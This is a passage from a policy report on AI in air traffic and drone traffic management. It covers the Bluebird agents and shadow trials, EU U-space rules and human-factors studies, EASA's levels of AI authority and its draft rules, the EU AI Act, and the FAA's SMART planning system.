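A licence also makes a person answerable for their work, but passing an exam can't make Hawk answerable. Keane and colleagues note that the Law Commission is examining liability in autonomous flight, but a controller supervising an agent would need to know who is liable before the first shift.

### An agent that checks before it acts

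A third agent tries to meet the safety standard directly. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe *Mallard*, which simulates every solution before issuing it. Every few seconds it takes these steps:

1. It draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes.
2. It simulates the next hour with normal conditions, different winds and slow pilots, and also simulates 15 minutes in which nobody can reach the aircraft by radio.
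3. If two aircraft come too close in any of these versions, it takes the earliest conflict and tries a ranked list of remedies that controllers would recognise, such as a change of level.
4. It simulates the whole sector again, because the remedy may have created another conflict, and goes back to try a different remedy if it can't clear up the consequences.
5. It issues each clearance when the aircraft reach the right positions, instead of at a fixed time.

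In the example above, Mallard's simulations should show that the direct descent fails when both the pilot and the aircraft are slow, and Mallard would then look for another option.

Mallard can search quickly because its designers have simplified the airspace. Aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. The two lanes are 7 miles apart and each aircraft stays within a mile of its lane, so aircraft in opposite lanes are always at least 5 miles apart. Two aircraft meeting head-on can each move into the lane on their left, and if the radio fails they stay there. The agent follows a chain of at most three remedies. With six options at each step, there are 6³ = 216 combinations, which a computer can search far more easily than every possible heading and level.

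This is the most promising answer so far to the safety grade, but Kent and colleagues had not yet run the full exam. They had explained the logic to controllers, whose reactions were encouraging, and tried a few simple exercises. Mallard also uses the Bluebird twin for its predictions, so an exam in the same twin could overstate its ability. If the model predicts descents incorrectly, the agent and the exam will share the error, like the two copies of the flight-plan software. Examiners could avoid this by simulating the aircraft with a different model.

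If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests, and they want Mallard to support controllers rather than replace them. But the controller would receive the traffic that Mallard could not handle, moments after it had changed two aircraft's levels. This is the kind of leftover task Bainbridge described, and the exam has no exercise for the controller who must take it over.

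### Live traffic, without live aircraft

The project's next step is to run an agent alongside real controllers. In the magazine Aerospace America, Karp and Iannotta describe a *shadow trial* planned for 2026. Live flight data would pass out of the Swanwick control centre through a one-way connection, and the agent would instruct simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers would compare its work with that of the controllers handling the real aircraft. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results promising.

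In January 2026, Keane and colleagues were still developing the ability to handle live data. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), posted in March, reports that the project won two national awards but does not mention a shadow trial.

Such a trial would be safe and realistic, but the comparison gets harder the longer it runs. As soon as the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulated traffic begins to differ from the real traffic. Aircraft in neighbouring sectors still follow the real controllers' instructions, so a simulated flight that leaves the sector at a different time may meet traffic that does not react to it. Researchers could restart the agent from the real traffic situation every twenty minutes or so, but they would then never see the results of its longer plans.

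According to Karp and Iannotta, the Turing Institute wants to find out how much an independent digital controller can do, and then work back to more realistic uses such as decision support. Marc Thomas of NATS adds that regulators may never consider higher levels of automation unless someone gives them a reason to. This is a sensible way to explore the technology, but it leaves the human controller's job until last, after the designers have decided how the agent plans and what it displays.

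The twin would allow the team to start on that job sooner. Controllers can already use it to take over individual aircraft and inspect an agent's plans. While a controller supervises an agent in a shadow run, the researchers could try the surprise-failure test suggested earlier for SESAR's safeguarder. Repeating the test with Hawk, Falcon and Mallard in the same traffic would show whether an agent with a satisfactory safety grade leaves controllers more time.

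## Drone traffic management without a controller

Bluebird's agents are learning a job that people already do well, but nobody has ever kept large numbers of drones apart manually, and planners don't intend anyone to. A Maastricht controller handles 20 to 25 aircraft at a time, and 25 aircraft make 300 pairs that could conflict. With 300 delivery drones over a city, there would be 44,850 pairs. Regulators have therefore assigned routine separation to software from the start.

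According to Cameron et al. (2024), drone traffic management came out of NASA research that adapted air traffic management to low airspace previously used almost exclusively by light aircraft. Americans call it uncrewed traffic management (UTM). The European version is U-space.

### How a drone gets permission to fly

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021), which has applied since January 2023, sets the rules for U-space. A government designates an area after assessing its risks, and nearly every drone that flies there must then use four digital services. Certified companies called U-space service providers supply them, and a drone operator can become its own provider. A flight goes through these steps:

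1. The operator registers with a national authority.
2. Before each flight, the operator sends the provider a request with the drone's serial number, its planned path in space and time, its endurance, and what it will do if it loses its control link.
3. The provider checks the request against airspace restrictions and every other approved plan. It accepts or rejects the request, and may propose an alternative. An acceptance includes limits on how far the drone may stray from its plan.
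4. When ready to take off, the operator asks the provider to activate the approval and waits for confirmation.
5. During the flight, the provider identifies the drone to the authorities and sends the operator information about nearby traffic. It keeps checking the approval against new restrictions and crewed aircraft in an emergency, and can change or withdraw it at any time.
6. If the government also requires conformance monitoring, the provider alerts the operator, other operators nearby and air traffic control when the drone breaks its limits.

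The check in step 3 is simple if each plan reserves a series of blocks of airspace. Two blocks clash if they overlap in length, width, height and time. On each of these four scales, a block from a₁ to b₁ overlaps one from a₂ to b₂ if

max(a₁, a₂) < min(b₁, b₂)

Suppose a delivery drone has approval to cross a river at 60 to 80 metres between 10:00 and 10:08. An inspection drone then requests the same stretch at 70 to 90 metres from 10:05 to 10:12. The heights overlap by 10 metres and the times by three minutes, so the provider rejects the request. It could offer 80 to 100 metres instead, or the requested height from 10:08.

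Special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority. All other flights are first come, first served, regardless of whether an inspection matters more than a delivery.

The American plan is similar. The FAA has proposed one set of rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, and another, Part 146, for companies that provide automated traffic services (AIN, 2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, these companies would compare flight plans before take-off and monitor whether drones keep to them, and drone operators could also provide the service themselves.

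### What is in service in 2026

Very little of this is in routine use. In April 2026 the consultancy Egis (2026) counted one operational U-space area, at San Salvo in Italy. Aviontourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025) describes it as an area for experimental flights and emergency operations, which the Italian authorities opened even though Amazon had abandoned its plan for drone deliveries in Italy. A second area, about 10 by 17 kilometres, inside Zurich's controlled airspace, is due to start at the end of 2026, according to the Swiss regulator FOCA's *Implementation of U-space in Zurich* (2026).

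EASA has proposed a lighter version of U-space, in which governments could drop flight-plan approval where there is little traffic. Drones would instead have to stay "well clear" of other aircraft during the flight. FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that approval is the hardest service to build when several providers share an area, because no two of them may approve overlapping plans at the same moment. FLARM sells collision-avoidance equipment and would benefit from the change, but its technical point is sound. People would also have less to do, because drones would be separated in the last minutes or seconds before a conflict rather than minutes or hours ahead. After a consultation meeting in July, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA/EC “U-space light” proposal hangs in the balance* (2026) reported that several governments and at least one trade association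 had concerns.

In the United States, operators still rely on case-by-case waivers to fly drones beyond their own sight (McNabb, 2026, *Beyond the Rule*). The FAA's deadline for the final rule on these flights, Part 108, is 7 December 2026, but the rule was still under government review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had reopened public comments on a proposal that crewed aircraft which don't broadcast their position should, in some circumstances, give way to drones. The proposal does badly on the fifth question, about responsibility and control, because a pilot would have to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see.

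### The people who remain

Drone operators have the most direct control. They file the plans, prepare for emergencies and must act on traffic information to avoid collisions. This is reasonable for someone flying one drone but doubtful when one person is responsible for twenty.

Controllers manage airspace rather than individual drones. Where U-space lies inside controlled airspace, the law requires drones to be kept apart from the crewed aircraft that controllers handle. When a helicopter needs to come through, controllers temporarily shrink the area open to drones, and the providers change or withdraw approvals to match. EASA guidance suggests doing this in stages, starting by lowering the ceiling, so that fewer drones are forced to land.

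The regulation requires a provider to have a contingency plan for its service and a plan for helping operators in an emergency. It doesn't mention anyone at the provider who watches the traffic, whereas SESAR names a safeguarder.

Governments make the broadest decisions, including where U-space applies, how well drones and services must perform, and which areas are closed. A city council that wants quiet evenings near a hospital has to influence these decisions well before any drone takes off.

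### The Computer in Brussels

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), a paper from Linköping University in Sweden, explores what a controller might do in such a system. It describes a workshop in which four people from airports and air traffic control placed no-fly zones in a simulated city and watched the drones reroute. The participants kept referring to "The Computer in Brussels", a central system whose orders they would have to follow. The researchers gave this name to an imagined autonomous manager of city drone traffic, and used six levels of "autonomy in cognitive control" to work out where a person could still influence it.

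| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | A delivery network or a noise problem |
| 5. Effects | What should the system achieve? | Safety, quiet, fast deliveries |
| 4. Values | How much of each? | A noise limit |
| 3. Generic plans | What kind of solution? | A no-fly zone, or a layer for each direction |
| 2. Implementation | How does it apply here? | The position and size of the zone |
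| 1. Physical | What does each drone do? | Steering one drone around a crane |

This scale differs from the SESAR and Sheridan automation levels, which describe how much the machine does. A person can have no control at level 1 of this scale and a great deal at level 3.

In the main simulation, two companies' delivery routes crossed. In the original scenario, a controller resolved the conflicts while the drones were flying. The researchers decided that this was too late and moved the task to before the services started. A person ran the traffic forward at high speed, with red crosses marking the predicted conflicts. They put no-fly zones around the two delivery hubs to keep out crossing traffic, then separated the remaining routes by height. The exercise took 3 minutes and 23 seconds, and the person never gave an instruction to an individual drone.

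The researchers deliberately kept the controller from working at level 1, because steering drones one at a time leaves no time to plan. The controller worked mainly at levels 2 and 3, within goals that other people had set. The controller had more options when planning before take-off than when intervening later.

That freedom depends on choices the designers made earlier. In a second workshop, five participants with air traffic control backgrounds discussed an ambulance helicopter that might land somewhere other than the hospital. One solution was to reserve a tube of airspace for it. But if the software lets drones fly freely and doesn't support tubes, the controller can't create one. The display showed conflicts but not crowds or noise, which also limited the controller by encouraging them to treat every problem as a conflict between drones.

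The study helps identify these limits, but it doesn't show that people can steer drone traffic well. The researchers played through the scenario themselves in a moderately realistic simulator and did not compare this way of working with others.

### What a supervisor needs to see

Zou and Borst (2023) at Delft asked what information a supervisor would want in *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*. They considered it still unclear who that supervisor would be. Earlier research suggested that controllers should not do the job alongside their normal traffic, so it might go to a drone pilot or engineer.

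Twelve licensed controllers and twelve drone operators or engineers, from Europe and China, answered an online questionnaire. It described software that reroutes drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport, in three situations: one drone on an unexpected route, a failure to find any safe route, and several drones at once. The participants rated how useful they found up to 20 items of information. These included details of the situation, such as the new route, its purpose and how close the aircraft would pass, and details of the algorithm, such as the routes it had explored and the cost it assigned to each.

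Both groups rated information about the situation significantly more useful than information about how the software found a route. One controller wrote of the software, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." They also cared more about the consequences of the new route than those of the old one. Wind was rated among the less useful items, and Zou and Borst suggest showing it as areas where a drone can't safely fly.

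The controllers rated information about the algorithm's workings significantly more useful when the algorithm had found no route than when there were several drones to watch. In busy traffic, they worried about having too much to read. The questionnaire did not combine the two situations, but a serious failure could happen in busy traffic, when a supervisor would need more detail and have less time to read it. As a compromise, participants' comments suggest showing the limit that blocks every route, such as the battery or the boundary of the permitted area, and leaving the search process for later analysis.

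Zou and Borst found no significant difference between controllers and drone operators, and suggest that one display might suit both. The evidence for this is weak, because a study with twelve people in each group will often miss all but very large differences. There were also signs that the groups differ, as drone operators liked to see the probability of a loss of separation, while a controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability". The participants also rated written descriptions, so their answers show what they expect to need. A simulation could show whether the information helps them act.

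### Whether rules can replace decisions

The Linköping researchers argue that controllers who set goals and plans, and leave the steering to software, may gain autonomy overall. Scale is the strongest argument for this. If nobody can follow 300 drones, a person asked to approve each turn would have responsibility without control. Rules also give two operators with identical requests the same answer, whichever provider they use and whoever is on shift.

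Rules also let more people influence how drone traffic is managed. Residents can argue for a noise limit or a different order of priority, whereas they can't influence a controller's decision about one drone. First come, first served favours companies that can book early, even though it looks neutral, and a government might reasonably prefer to reserve some capacity for small operators. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, and making the rule public at least lets people see what was chosen.

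The demand is still mostly hypothetical, though. In 2025, Spain's air traffic control company, ENAIRE (2026), recorded 7,570 drone operations that needed prior coordination, or about 21 a day, which people can handle.

The main objection concerns emergencies. Suppose an ambulance helicopter flying at 120 knots is 6 nautical miles, or three minutes, away. Three operators are each responsible for 20 of the 60 drones in its path. If an operator needs 15 seconds to move one drone, clearing them all takes five minutes. Even the planning exercise in the Swedish simulation took more than three minutes. Participants in the second workshop also concluded that a task has to be automated or delegated if the person won't have time to react.

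A controller could still close the whole block of airspace with one instruction. This is crude, but it does not require understanding any individual flight, so it is a better emergency control than a screen full of drones. The instruction works only if the providers' software and the links to the drones are working. If they fail, each drone relies on its own sensors and the procedure its operator filed before take-off, and the people on duty may be unable to change the outcome.

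The claim that people's influence can move to goals and rules therefore holds for ordinary traffic and for emergencies that somebody has planned for. In other emergencies, people have only the influence they exercised beforehand. Governments could strengthen that influence by requiring providers to simulate new rules before using them, including what happens when a provider's service stops. They should also name a person on duty who can close an area, and have that person practise, because closing an area safely takes skill and emergencies are too rare for people to learn it on the job. Losing manual skills is less of a concern than it is for controllers of airliners, because nobody managing drone traffic has such skills to lose.

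### What passenger aviation could borrow

Some of this approach would also suit airliner traffic. Flow managers already influence groups of flights before departure, and they could use fast simulations to compare rules for a busy afternoon. The Delft results also support displays that show consequences first, and show the relevant limit when the software is stuck.

Some designs already apply a first come, first served rule. The route planner that Zou and colleagues built for en-route traffic treats aircraft already in the sector as obstacles and sends new arrivals around them. A controller might prefer to turn the earlier aircraft if that causes less delay overall. A control centre that adopts such a planner should choose this rule deliberately, with its controllers, and let them make exceptions.

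The emergency fallback for drones wouldn't work for airliners. Many drones can hover or land within minutes with nobody on board, although people on the ground may still be at risk. Closing a block of airspace full of airliners would only push them into neighbouring sectors. U-space can also refuse a flight that doesn't fit, whereas air traffic management has to accommodate an airliner that arrives after ten hours in the air.

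U-space rules keep drones away from airliners under air traffic control, so in the near future even a perfect record at San Salvo or Zurich would give a regulator little evidence about software that has to keep two airliners apart.

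## Two regulators: EASA's draft AI rules and the FAA's SMART system

Regulators have to judge software for airliners before they have much experience of it. In Europe, EASA is writing detailed requirements for AI that pilots and controllers might use, although few such systems are in service. In the United States, the FAA has already introduced an AI planning system called SMART nationwide and has promised that people will keep making the decisions.

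### Six levels of authority

EASA's scale depends on who makes a decision and whether a person can reverse it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes three main levels. AI assists people at level 1, takes some decisions itself under human oversight at level 2, and runs an operation with little or no human intervention at level 3. Level 0 covers AI that processes information without any link to decisions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the two parts of each main level. The table adds an example of each part from en-route control and the closest SESAR level.

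| EASA level | Who decides | Example | Nearest SESAR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Augmentation | The person, with better information | Software predicts climb rates and highlights possible conflicts | 0 |
| 1B. Assistance with decisions | The person, with advice | Software ranks three turns that would resolve a conflict | 1 and 2 |
| 2A. Cooperation | The system, as the person directs | A controller delegates a flight, and software clears it to its exit level | 2 and 3 |
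| 2B. Collaboration | Both, and they redistribute tasks as they go | Software takes over several flights when it detects that the controller is busy | 3 |
| 3A. Advanced automation, with override | The system, though a person can overrule it | Software separates all cruising traffic and alerts a safeguarder if it has trouble | 4 |
| 3B. Advanced automation, without override | The system alone | Smoke empties the control room, and software keeps aircraft apart until the sector is clear | None of the four |

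SESAR's level 2 is the hardest to place on EASA's scale. A system that offers its best solution and waits for the controller belongs at 1B, but one that also carries out the solution is closer to 2A.

EASA calls level 2 *human-AI teaming* and associates it with systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. In cooperation, the division of tasks is fixed in advance and the system reports what it has done. In collaboration, the person and the system also share an understanding of the situation and can change the plan together. The software in the Delft experiment with Maastricht controllers would count as cooperation at best, because it had no information about the controller's plans and did not announce its own.

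### What EASA would require at levels 1 and 2

EASA published its first roadmap for AI in February 2020 and its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. It is general, so the same requirements would apply to a cockpit, a maintenance hangar and a control room.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide from a website for drone pilots, summarises the main clauses. DS.AI.170, the clause on human-centred design, requires the system to explain itself to its users, support a shared awareness of the situation, and allow people and AI to reassign tasks and deal with errors. In the guide's example, an assistant that suggests solutions to conflicts would have to explain its reasoning clearly and let the controller override it immediately.

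The proposal builds on EASA's 2024 concept paper, which separates two kinds of explanation. EASA treats *operational explainability*, meant for the person doing the work, as part of human factors. It puts explanations for developers, and for investigators after an event, under software assurance. For the crossing conflict in the first section, the controller might see "left 11 degrees, passes 8 miles behind", while the system stores the predicted speeds and the turns it rejected. The MAHALO results suggested that such an explanation should be judged by whether it makes people reject bad advice more often.

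For human oversight, EASA wants "a clear and workable human role", with training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery worked out. In its September paper, it warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Answering that question takes measurements. In the example of the storm and the two head-on aircraft, a regulator would need to know R, the time a controller needs to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic and decide what to do.

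The ethics requirements cover fairness, discrimination and public confidence. Fairness matters in air traffic control because a program that delays flights can easily favour one airline over another. EASA also includes deskilling in its concept paper's ethics assessment, and expects applicants to assess the risk and reduce it through training. The framework therefore touches on all five questions used to examine each case in this report, but applicants have to answer most of them themselves.

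According to the 120magl guide, EASA's proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in use, and combinations of different AI techniques with a high impact on safety. To update a model, developers would have to train it offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that it chose the exclusions deliberately, so that innovation can develop within manageable limits.

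Software that separates airliners could well fall outside those limits. ARGOS, the Maastricht system, combines learned predictions of climb and speed with a rule-based search for clearances, so it might count as a combination of techniques. Hawk, the Bluebird agent, follows rules that its developers wrote. Existing safety rules for air traffic systems apply to such software whatever EASA decides about AI, but a controller supervising 25 aircraft can lose track of the traffic whether the software learned its methods from data or programmers wrote them.

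### How a company would show compliance

An applicant would work through roughly these steps:

1. Describe what the system is for, the conditions in which it may operate, and its level.
2. Assess each hazard on a scale from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect on safety, and estimate how often it could occur.
3. Use the result to set an assurance level, from AL2 to AL6, which determines how much evidence EASA expects.
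4. Collect the evidence on training data, performance, explanations and the human role, and document it.
5. Monitor the system in service against measurable indicators, and keep records that investigators can follow.

EASA would also publish acceptable means of compliance, which describe recognised ways of meeting a requirement. A company may use another method if it can show that the method works equally well.

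The rarest category on the likelihood scale, "extremely improbable", means less than once in a billion hours. Nobody can demonstrate this by testing, because 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the system's design and the other safeguards that would catch a mistake, and a company may want to count the controller as one of those safeguards.

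The rate of uncaught errors is the rate at which the software makes dangerous errors multiplied by the fraction the controller misses. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. To bring the uncaught rate down to one in a billion hours, the controller could miss only one error in 10,000. In the 2001 monitoring experiment, controllers missed about 15% of conflicts in moderate traffic. If they missed software errors at the same rate, supervision would reduce the rate of dangerous errors by a factor of less than seven, when a factor of 10,000 is needed. TCAS and the pilots would catch some of the remaining errors. This is a good reason to leave the most dangerous functions out of the first set of rules.

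EASA's September paper suggests that tools aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. This is reasonable for a program that drafts a chart which a cartographer then checks line by line. It could weaken the requirements if companies were allowed to apply the same reasoning to advice for controllers. They would save money by asserting that a controller checks every clearance, a task Bainbridge called impossible. A regulator should accept that claim only if controllers have caught errors inserted deliberately at realistic traffic levels.

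Documents alone may not be enough either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why a checklist may fail to show that oversight works. An inspector can confirm that a workstation has an override button and that controllers have attended a course without knowing whether the controllers would press the button in time.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a control room

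The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 14, human oversight of high-risk systems should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to a summary by VDE, a German technology association, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, guard against automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine too readily), reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system, or specifies them for the organisation that uses it.

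The Act's only requirement on automation bias is that the overseer be able to remain aware of the tendency. That awareness is hard to maintain, though, and the controllers in Willems and Truitt's study did not notice that monitoring had reduced their understanding of the traffic.

The stop button is also less useful in air traffic control than in most industries. An operator can stop a faulty hiring program and let the applications wait, but a supervisor who stops the separation software takes on all its traffic at once. In air traffic control, a right to stop therefore has to mean a right to take over the traffic gradually, with enough time and staff.

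None of this binds a control centre directly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that later rules take the requirements for high-risk AI into account. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) expected this to affect airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA and the European Commission will therefore decide how Article 14 applies to controllers. This lets specialists adapt the idea of a stop button to moving aircraft, but a duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to comply with them.

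EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the rules that EASA intends to change, including those for air traffic services, ground equipment, U-space and controllers' licences. The licensing rules may matter most for controllers' skills. EASA could use them to settle whether hours spent supervising an AI count as practice, a question that Project Bluebird raises for the CAA.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay would matter less in aviation than elsewhere, because EASA still has to write the rules that would put those duties into effect.

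### Level 3 and the absent supervisor

Level 3 has draft guidance but no proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new version of its concept paper, which extends the earlier guidance to advanced automation and more AI techniques. EASA took comments until 12 August. The new version covers operations in which the person "may be either remotely present, or not present".

EASA also calls this framework human-centric. That is hard to reconcile with Billings's view that a fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred. It may be possible to design a level 3 system in the interests of passengers and the public and regulate it strictly, but the promise of a meaningful role for the controller no longer applies at 3B and is doubtful at 3A. SESAR's safeguarder is a 3A role, so Europe's plan for 2045 depends on the part of the framework that EASA has developed least.

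Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. This would leave ten years between the first level 3A approval and SESAR's target. It would also prevent Maastricht from letting an AI issue clearances at night until 2035, unless EASA approved it sooner or did not count it as AI.

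### The response to the proposal

EASA took comments on the November proposal until March 2026. In September it had not yet published its replies, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It had also not yet issued the second proposal, which it had planned for 2026. That proposal will apply the general requirements to each part of aviation, so it should contain most of what a control centre needs to know.

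The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that grant AI even limited operational authority. Taken literally, this would rule out all of level 2. It is also stricter than current practice, because pilots already have to follow TCAS instructions, although TCAS II isn't AI. The association's argument that AI should meet the same standards as any other safety-critical equipment is stronger.

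Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that companies are assessing whether the cost of compliance will slow development. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the FAA were in the group that drafted the proposal. The group's members bring expertise that EASA needs, but several of them also sell systems that the rules would cover.

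Aviation professionals are also cautious about AI. In an EASA survey on ethics, about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their concerns included the limits of AI's performance, privacy and liability. Respondents who rejected one use may have accepted others, so the figure does not show that two-thirds oppose AI altogether.

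### What SMART does

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) would sit at about level 1B on EASA's scale. The FAA awarded the contract to the software company Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026 (FAA, 2026, *MODERN SKIES*). The contract is worth $875 million and also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre. The agency began using SMART at Washington-area airports on 21 September (Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*), and by 11 November it was in use nationwide (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*).

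The software combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, to forecast where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway at the same time. It then recommends changes to routes and departure times, and updates these recommendations as conditions change. The FAA calls these clashes "conflicts", meaning conflicts between schedules hours or weeks ahead, not two aircraft coming within 5 miles of each other. The users are traffic managers, the American equivalent of Europe's flow managers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

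Early warning can help managers reduce disruption to flights. Suppose a sector can take 50 flights an hour, and airlines have scheduled 40 between seven and eight o'clock, 60 between eight and nine, and 40 between nine and ten. If nobody acts before eight, flights start to queue. The last of the 60 waits 12 minutes, the queue does not clear until ten, and the delays total 600 minutes. If managers know about the problem the day before, they can also move some flights earlier. No flight then has to move by more than six minutes in either direction, and the changes total 300 minutes. Futurism reports that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has talked of moving flights by a few minutes up to 45 days ahead.

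The example assumes that the forecast is right and that airlines can bring flights forward, which is much easier weeks ahead than on the day. Somebody also has to choose which flights move. Moving a flight by six minutes may not matter to one airline but may make another's passengers miss a connection, so even a mathematically optimal plan involves a decision about fairness.

### Assurances and doubts

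Officials have consistently said that SMART will not replace controllers. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for separation. Travel Tomorrow reports that Duffy answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace a controller in managing the airspace. E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that two of the three companies that competed for the contract also said SMART would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions. Nick Daniels, president of the American controllers' union, has similarly described SMART as preplanning that leaves people to separate aircraft.

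These statements are believable because SMART does not issue clearances. But they are mostly about controllers, while SMART most directly affects the decisions of traffic managers.

Errors in SMART's planning can still affect controllers, who remain responsible for separation. If SMART predicts that a sector will have 18 aircraft and 24 arrive, the controller has 276 pairs of aircraft to watch instead of 153. The FAA also hopes to use the improved planning to make room for new airlines and air taxis. A sector that runs closer to its limit every day has less slack when a forecast is wrong. Controllers could reasonably ask to see how often the forecasts are too low, and by how much.

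Airlines for America, the trade association of the large airlines, supports the programme and expects more efficient routes and more predictable capacity. Some airlines already know the supplier's software. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that it took a while to convince dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, the staff who plan and follow flights, that the tool was "a decision-making aid". It also mentions sceptics who wonder whether software that helps one airline's dispatchers can work for the whole country. Their doubt is fair, because the FAA's decisions change every airline's traffic, whereas a single airline plans around the traffic of others.

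Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics think SMART will not solve the larger problems of American air traffic control. One of those problems is staffing. The FAA remains short of controllers, and government auditors found in January that hiring and certification had not kept pace with air travel (Chappell, 2026). Smoother schedules could ease the work at a short-staffed centre but would not give it more controllers.

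It is too early for useful results. SMART has been in service for less than three months, and delays vary so much with the weather that an autumn with few delays would be weak evidence that the system works. Introducing it in one region at a time could have provided a comparison, but the report of nationwide use came only 51 days after the Washington launch. Researchers could still match days with similar weather and traffic before and after the change. They should count separately the flights that left on time because someone had moved the scheduled departure and the flights that actually took less time.

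### Do managers judge the recommendations?

Traffic managers usually have more time than controllers to judge advice, and a mistake usually costs money before it endangers anyone. Managers may also have information that the software lacks, such as a supervisor's warning that two people have called in sick.

The number of recommendations could undo this advantage. FAA head Bryan Bedford says staff deal with thousands of scheduling conflicts every day. If SMART made a recommendation for 3,000 of them and a manager took five minutes to check each one, the checking would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Managers would have to approve recommendations in groups, or set rules for the kinds of change that need no individual check. The people who manage drone traffic may end up working this way too. Both approaches are legitimate, but with either one the FAA would have to describe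 the manager's job as setting limits rather than making each decision.

As with controllers, an acceptance rate would not show whether managers use their judgement. A better measure is

J = P(reject | flawed) − P(reject | sound)

If J is zero, a manager rejects good and bad recommendations at the same rate and adds nothing. Two controllers in the MUFASA discussion had the same acceptance rate, but J is about 0.75 for the one who caught most of the flawed advice and about −0.09 for the one who caught none.

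The FAA could measure this by having managers work through recordings of past days with SMART's recommendations. Experimenters would put errors in some of the recommendations, for example by using an old runway closure or leaving out a line of storms. On a random sample of real days, managers could also write down their own plan before seeing SMART's. If the plans often differ but managers nearly always adopt SMART's without stating a reason, they are probably passing on SMART's plans without evaluating them. They might instead have learned that SMART's plans are usually better, so the tests with deliberate errors are needed to tell the difference.

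Managers need a basis for disagreeing with the system's recommendations. Nobody can check 200 streams of data, but a display could show which constraint led to a recommendation, how old the data is, and which flights would be worse off. Managers also need to be free to disagree. Airlines see the same forecasts as the FAA, so they may notice when a manager departs from the most efficient plan, and the FAA has announced a goal of zero delays at the start of the day. These pressures give managers the same incentive to accept advice that controllers have when their rejections are logged.

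### The FAA's policy on AI assurance

The FAA set out its general approach in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap is a non-binding plan, and much of it concerns equipment on aircraft. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation rules, use standards that industry agrees on, and introduce AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. Like EASA, it separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which is harder to assure.

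One of the FAA's principles is to avoid treating AI as if it were a person. EASA's use of terms like teams and collaboration suggests the opposite. The difference is partly stylistic, but the FAA's wording is safer on questions of blame, because talk of a team encourages the idea of shared responsibility found in SESAR's plan.

The FAA probably does not need a new law to go further in regulating AI. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses AI on aircraft and in air traffic control as a test case for how agencies can apply powers they already have.

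### Requirements first or service first

The two approaches are hard to compare because EASA is drafting rules for all of aviation, including tools that advise on separation, while SMART is a single planning system. Under EASA's proposal, SMART would probably need much less evidence than a tool that advises controllers. EASA's rules are not in force, so a European company could introduce a similar planning tool under existing law.

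The best argument for the FAA's approach is that it produces experience. SMART entered use 91 days after the contract, whereas EASA has worked on AI since before 2020 without completing a rule. Regulators who wait may also write requirements for the wrong dangers. Managers using SMART during a real storm will reveal problems that no drafting group would predict. The risk is tolerable as long as the older systems keep running and controllers still separate the traffic.

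The argument for setting requirements first is that a system becomes very hard to withdraw once airlines have built their schedules around it and experienced planners have retired. Developers can change a display, a warning time or a training plan cheaply during design, but only at great expense afterwards. A controller or a union can also enforce a written requirement, but not a promise a minister makes on television.

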